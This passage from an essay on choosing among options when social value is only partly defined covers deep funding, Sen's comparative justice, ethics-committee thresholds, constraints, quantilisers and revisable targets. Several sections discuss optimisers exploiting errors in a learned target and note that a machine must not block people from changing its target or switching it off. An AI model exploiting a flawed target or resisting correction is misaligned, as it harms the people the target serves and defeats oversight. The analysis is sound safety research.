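This would help with cases unlike the ones people have judged, where a score learned from comparisons is least reliable. But somebody has to decide what counts as a genuine value. Edelman and colleagues object that attempts to clean up preferences borrow such standards from outside, and say it is better to state the standards openly. They add that even choosing which comparisons to put to people requires some theory of what people value. That is a good argument for openness, but the trustees would still need a way to decide what to do when two genuine values conflict. Applicants could also learn to supply the approved reasons, as bidders for government contracts learn to write good proposals.

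Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. Nobody yet knows whether a thick model would withstand heavy optimisation better than a reward model does.

### Deep funding

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed using human judgement more sparingly. His scheme, deep funding, began at the end of 2024 and is meant to divide money among a very large number of software projects that depend on one another, a task that overwhelmed Optimism's voters. It represents the projects as a network in which each link has a weight, the share of the credit for one project that belongs to another. Because nobody could judge thousands of links by hand, anyone may submit a complete set of weights, normally produced with AI, and a human jury answers questions about a small sample. The scheme then divides the money according to the submissions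 that agree best with the jury.

Suppose a juror says that the programmer's library contributed four times as much to an application as the writer's guide. One submission gives the library 75 per cent of the credit and the guide 25 per cent, a ratio of 3, and another gives them 90 and 10 per cent, a ratio of 9. One way to score a submission is to square the difference between the natural logarithms of its ratio and the juror's. The penalties are then about 0.08 and 0.66, so the first submission does better. Each submission's total is the sum of its penalties over all the sampled questions.

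The jury can spend an hour on a question that an Optimism voter had to answer in minutes. If the organisers keep the jury's answers secret until submissions close, competitors also can't tune their weights to them, so the search exploits the jury's mistakes less than training against a reward model exploits that model's mistakes. This protection weakens if the organisers reuse the same questions, or if so many people enter that the winner is mostly lucky.

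Spot checks test only whether a submission agrees with the jury. If jurors give too much credit to famous projects, the most successful submissions will do the same across the whole network, including the links that no juror examined. Jurors must also decide what a share of the credit means when an application would be useless if either of two libraries were missing. As with any learned target, a model can extend the jury's answer to thousands of cases only if the jury has settled on one.

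## Using social value without a complete definition

The trustees may never agree how much a theorem is worth compared with a child's wellbeing, but they still have £120,000 to give away. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, observed that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Sen thinks it should have eaten either one, since starving was clearly worse than both.

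The fund might manage fairly well with an incomplete definition of social value. The trustees could rely only on comparisons they are sure of, judge only whether a project is good enough, limit what a project may do, search less hard for the best project, or change the target as they learn.

### Comparing options without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argued that people can tell which of two societies is more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would be. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen compares this to judging paintings, where someone can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be. As Valentini explains, Sen also thinks that knowing the ideal wouldn't be enough to rank the alternatives. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may like a mixture of the two least,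 even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

Sen's other example is that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. La Vie des idées (2010) replies that everyone agrees to compare mountains by height, but people disagree about whether to compare societies by liberty or happiness. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it shows only that comparisons need a standard, not an ideal.

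Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that some choices need an ideal, because a country might reach a more just state in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) describes a similar problem in optimisation, where a climber who only goes up gets stuck on top of a small hill and never reaches the mountain. Sen could answer that the country should compare whole futures, including the sacrifice, and that this doesn't require an ideal. But people's judgements about whole futures are much less reliable than their judgements about two childminders.

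Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, agrees that a practical choice doesn't require a line between just and unjust, as long as a theory ranks the available options. The trustees don't have a complete ranking either, but Sen thinks they can choose without one. In an example from Gray's *Optimization and Maximization*, somebody can't rank saving a life against either of two cash prizes, but can rule out the smaller prize because the larger one is better.

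### Keeping what all reasonable weights agree on

The trustees can rule out options the same way when they disagree about weights. Suppose a homework club also applies for the money. All the trustees think wellbeing should get between 55 and 70 per cent of the weight and knowledge the rest, but they can't agree on an exact figure.

| | Wellbeing | Knowledge | Total at 55% wellbeing | Total at 70% wellbeing |
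|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework club | 6 | 5 | 5.55 | 5.70 |
| Childminder | 8 | 1 | 4.85 | 5.90 |
| Library | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mathematician | 2 | 9 | 5.15 | 4.10 |
| Duplicate library | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Each total changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so a proposal that beats another at both ends of the range beats it everywhere in between. The club beats the library, the mathematician and the duplicate at both ends, so the trustees can reject all three. To choose between the remaining two, the club and the childminder, the trustees need only decide whether wellbeing deserves more than two-thirds of the weight, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

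This method still needs a score for each kind of value and a range of acceptable weights. A trustee who would give wellbeing only 45 per cent of the weight would rank the mathematician first. If the trustees can't agree on a range, they can reject a proposal only when another scores higher on every kind of value. With 1,000 proposals whose scores on different kinds of value are unrelated, this rule would typically leave seven or eight proposals if there are two kinds of value, but about 157 if there are five.

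Agreement across weights also doesn't correct a false score. If an applicant exaggerates on both counts, his proposal may win under every weighting.

### Asking for enough social value

The trustees could instead ask whether each proposal has enough social value, as committees do when they decide whether a clinical study may go ahead. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, required experiments on people to be likely to produce "fruitful results for the good of society". In 2000, Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady listed social or scientific value first among seven requirements for ethical clinical research. The 2016 international guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences require a study to have enough social value to justify its risks, costs and burdens, but not to be the most valuable study the researchers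 could have run.

Under those guidelines, a committee considers how serious the health problem is, how promising the approach is, and whether there is a better way to tackle it. A well-designed trial can still fail if it measures something that would never change what doctors do. Riskier studies need more value, so a study that gives healthy volunteers an experimental drug needs much more than a survey of sleeping habits, which needs very little. The committee has no formula for this and must use its judgement.

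An ethics committee also depends on what researchers tell it. In 2008, Kevin Hill and colleagues used internal company documents to show that Merck's marketing division had developed a trial of the painkiller Vioxx to encourage doctors to prescribe it. Merck had hidden that purpose from the participants, the doctors running the trial and the ethics committees.

In 2015, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer questioned whether research must have social value at all. Adults are allowed to take dangerous jobs that are of little use to anyone, so it isn't obvious why they shouldn't be allowed to consent to a study of little value. One answer is that volunteers usually can't tell a worthless study from a useful one and rely on the ethics committee to do so.

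A threshold needs a measure that is accurate near the cutoff, but the measure does not have to rank the options above it. This is also a weakness for the fund, because the childminder, the library and the mathematician would probably all pass, and the trustees would have to draw lots or find another reason to choose.

In 2025, B Lab, a non-profit that certifies companies as "B Corporations", replaced its single points threshold with minimum requirements on seven topics, including climate, human rights and fair work. Previously, a company needed 80 points on an assessment worth about 200, and could make up for a poor record on the climate with a good one on pay. B Lab said this let companies do well in some areas and neglect others. The new requirements vary with a company's size and industry, and more of them apply three and five years after certification.

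Dr. Bronner's, an American soap maker with over 200 points, announced shortly before the new standards came out that it would give up its certification. It objected to sharing the label with multinationals that hadn't had their main supply chains independently certified. Separate minimums don't resolve this complaint, because they can be set too low as easily as a required total can. They also exclude a company that excels on six topics and narrowly fails the seventh, while admitting one that barely passes all seven. B Lab no longer has to decide how much pay should count relative to climate, but it has to justify seven separate minimums, and buyers lose a score that showed which companies had gone furthest.

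### Limits and goals

In mathematics, a constraint is a requirement that every option must meet. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, explain how much can depend on whether a designer treats a value as a constraint or as the goal. A constraint rules out some options but does not affect the choice among the rest. If a housing developer has to include some cheap flats, the most profitable plan will usually include exactly the minimum.

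Making a value the goal leads to a different error. Car makers advertise safety as their highest aim, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a car is safest if it is never driven.

They also describe a city that can either hire private bus companies, which maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poor areas, or run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Invented figures illustrate how much the results of the two options could differ.

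| Plan | Profit | People in poor areas with a bus nearby |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 million | 10,000 |
| B | £1 million | 30,000 |
| C | £0 | 45,000 |
| D | −£20 million | 50,000 |

If the contract requires service for 10,000 people, a private company chooses A. A public agency that must break even chooses C. An agency told to maximise access with no limit on losses chooses D, and pays £4,000 for each person it serves beyond those C would serve. If the city requires service for 50,000 people without a loss, no plan meets both requirements.

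A limit implies a price for what it protects, as a department's choice between bids does. Raising the minimum from 10,000 to 30,000 people costs the company £2 million, or £100 for each extra person.

Some limits can protect values that the target leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine keeps every omitted good exactly as it was, and its target agrees with true value when those goods stay fixed, any gain on the target is a gain in true value. In the earlier example, which started with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone raised the total only to 4.25. If beauty has to stay at 2, happiness can reach 4 and the total rises to 6. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a machine preserve a large and unknown set of goods, and somebody who forgot to put clean air in the target may also forget to protect it.

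Kloumann and Tygert would prefer designers to imitate the law, which mostly prohibits particular kinds of harm and responds to new ones as they appear. They think setting boundaries can be more robust than maximising a number when people disagree or cheat, unless too many people test the boundaries. That exception matters because an optimiser searching a billion options will try every gap in the rules. The trustees would also still need a goal for choosing among the grants the rules permit.

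### Searching less hard

If hard searches find the errors in a target, the trustees could ask their assistant to search less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantiliser" to do this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a distribution of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It then ranks these by score and picks at random from the best few per cent.

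Suppose the assistant has a million ordinary proposals. Ten are disasters, but errors in the target give them the highest scores. The other scores are accurate and follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Picks at random from | Proposals in the group | Average value if not a disaster | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
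| Best 10% | 100,000 | 68 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best 1% | 10,000 | 77 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 1 in 10 |
| Best 0.001% | 10 | None left | Certain |

An assistant that picked the highest-scoring proposal would be certain to pick a disaster. Picking at random from the top 1 per cent gives the trustees much better proposals than picking at random from all of them, with only a small risk, even though nobody knows which ten are dangerous. Taylor proved a general limit on this risk. Choosing at random from the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random choice from all the options, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times.

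*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a machine that sees false rewards in a few situations. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, one situation in 10,000 shows a false reward, and at least one in 100 shows 0.99 or more. At most 1 per cent of those high-reward situations can be false, so a machine that picks among them at random will get an average true reward of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A machine that always chose the highest visible reward could get a true reward of 0.

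Both results depend on errors being rare among ordinary options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) tests this with a simple model of a machine choosing between possible outputs. Without optimisation, the average true reward is about 0.31. When the target overrates outputs that are initially rare, unrestricted optimisation first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 at the strongest pressure shown. A method with a fixed limit on how far it can move from the starting mixture of outputs ends at 0.60. But when the largest error is on an output that was already common, the starting mixture is not a safe one to stay near, and the limited method can end at 0.04, far worse than no optimisation.

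A quantiliser therefore needs a trustworthy source of ordinary options as well as a score. The fund could use its past applications, but a government facing a new kind of crisis might have nothing comparable. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of how to choose the percentage. Each reduction seems to improve the results until they suddenly fail, as they do between the last two rows of the table.

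Small risks also accumulate. An assistant with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster per decision has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser designing a new machine has no special reason to make it another quantiliser. MIRI is more hopeful that a quantiliser would avoid handing its work to a maximiser, provided that ordinary people rarely do so, which again depends on the source of options.

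Marklund and colleagues, who proved how much information a safe target for a powerful optimiser must contain, also have a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". The baseline is a random choice among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about people's values or how the world works. An optimiser then raises its target's score, with a penalty for moving away from that baseline. For any amount of information, however small, some target containing no more than that amount does better on average than the baseline at some level of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that the policies that looked equally good sometimes turn out to differ.

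Suppose the fund has two applications that look equally good, but one is worth 60 and the other 40. Drawing lots gives an average of 50. A weak hint that raises the chance of picking the better one to 51 per cent increases the average to 50.2.

The law doesn't predict how large the improvement will be, and it doesn't cover every poor target. The trustees also can't use it to work out where to stop, because that would take at least some reliable judgements of the results. Marklund and colleagues accept that holding a machine back limits the good it can do as well as the harm. The law shows that a very poor definition can still be useful, but it doesn't refute the claim that optimisation needs a definition, because anyone who relies on this approach has stopped trying to find the best option.

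### Revising the target

The failure theorems mostly assume a fixed target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when people can inspect the world at regular intervals and then give the machine a new target or switch it off. In the worst case, this doesn't help, because between inspections the machine could destroy an enormous amount of something the target omits in return for a tiny gain in its score. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

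They get a better result by assuming that the machine never wastes resources, so it reduces one good only to provide more of another. The target should then include the goods for which people currently value an extra unit most, relative to the resources it takes. If it does, any rise in the score near the starting point will be a real improvement.

Suppose the world starts with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, which uses all its resources and gives a total of 6. An extra unit of beauty would take far fewer resources than an extra unit of happiness, so the target should be beauty. As the machine converts happiness into beauty, the total rises to 6.64, when there are about 3.32 units of each. The total then falls, and once beauty passes 4 it is lower than at the start, so people have until then to change the target. With more goods, the process can stall before it reaches the best outcome.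 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it will reach that outcome if people keep naming the goods that add the most and least value for the resources they use, and the machine changes only those goods.

People can use this method without writing down everything they value, but they have to notice changes in goods that the target omits and judge what matters most at the time. They also have to react faster than the machine does damage, and the machine must not stop them from changing the target. Facebook's staff could change their formula at any time, yet more than two and a half years passed before the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

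A 2026 proposal for designing institutions treats any target as a temporary stand-in for how much people will regret the results decades later, judged by what they turn out to want. Nobody can measure that regret in advance, so the designer uses a "social utility function" instead. Machine learning similarly uses a surrogate loss, a quantity that a program can easily minimise in place of the one its designers care about. On this view, the designer should ask whether doing well on the stand-in leads to low regret, how large the gap between the two is, and what happens when the stand-in is heavily optimised.

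These are good questions, but the comparison has a weakness: engineers can check a surrogate by counting a program's mistakes on new examples, while a government would have to wait decades, by which time its own policies would have changed what people want. The maker of an addictive phone game could do very well by this standard if players came to want nothing else. The proposal recognises that institutions shape preferences, and suggests aiming to preserve people's ability to pursue whatever goals they turn out to have. That would count against the game, but somebody must still decide which abilities matter most, and the proposal describes an important step in its argument as an unverified conjecture.

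According to the same proposal, whoever writes a target tends to build their own interests into it. This applies to revisions too. If only the trustees can change the fund's target, they may gradually adapt it to the projects they like. If applicants have a vote, they will favour criteria they already meet. The five children can't take part, and most people who might one day use the theorem aren't born yet. A rule for combining everyone's proposed revisions would also be subject to Arrow's theorem.

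Some people would say that the fund needs only a fair procedure, and that whatever the procedure produces is right. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls contrasted gambling with criminal trials. When people gamble on fair terms, any result is fair, because there is no separate standard for who should win. But a trial is meant to convict the guilty, so it can fail even if everyone follows the rules.

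If revising a target is like gambling, the trustees can't say that a revision made it worse. They probably want to be able to, for instance if a properly conducted vote led the fund to pay for the duplicate library. So they need some standard outside the procedure, though not necessarily a complete one. Courts learned from DNA tests that some convictions were wrong, even though the tests couldn't settle every case. The trustees could similarly keep a list of past grants that nearly everyone now considers good or bad, and check each new version of the target against it.
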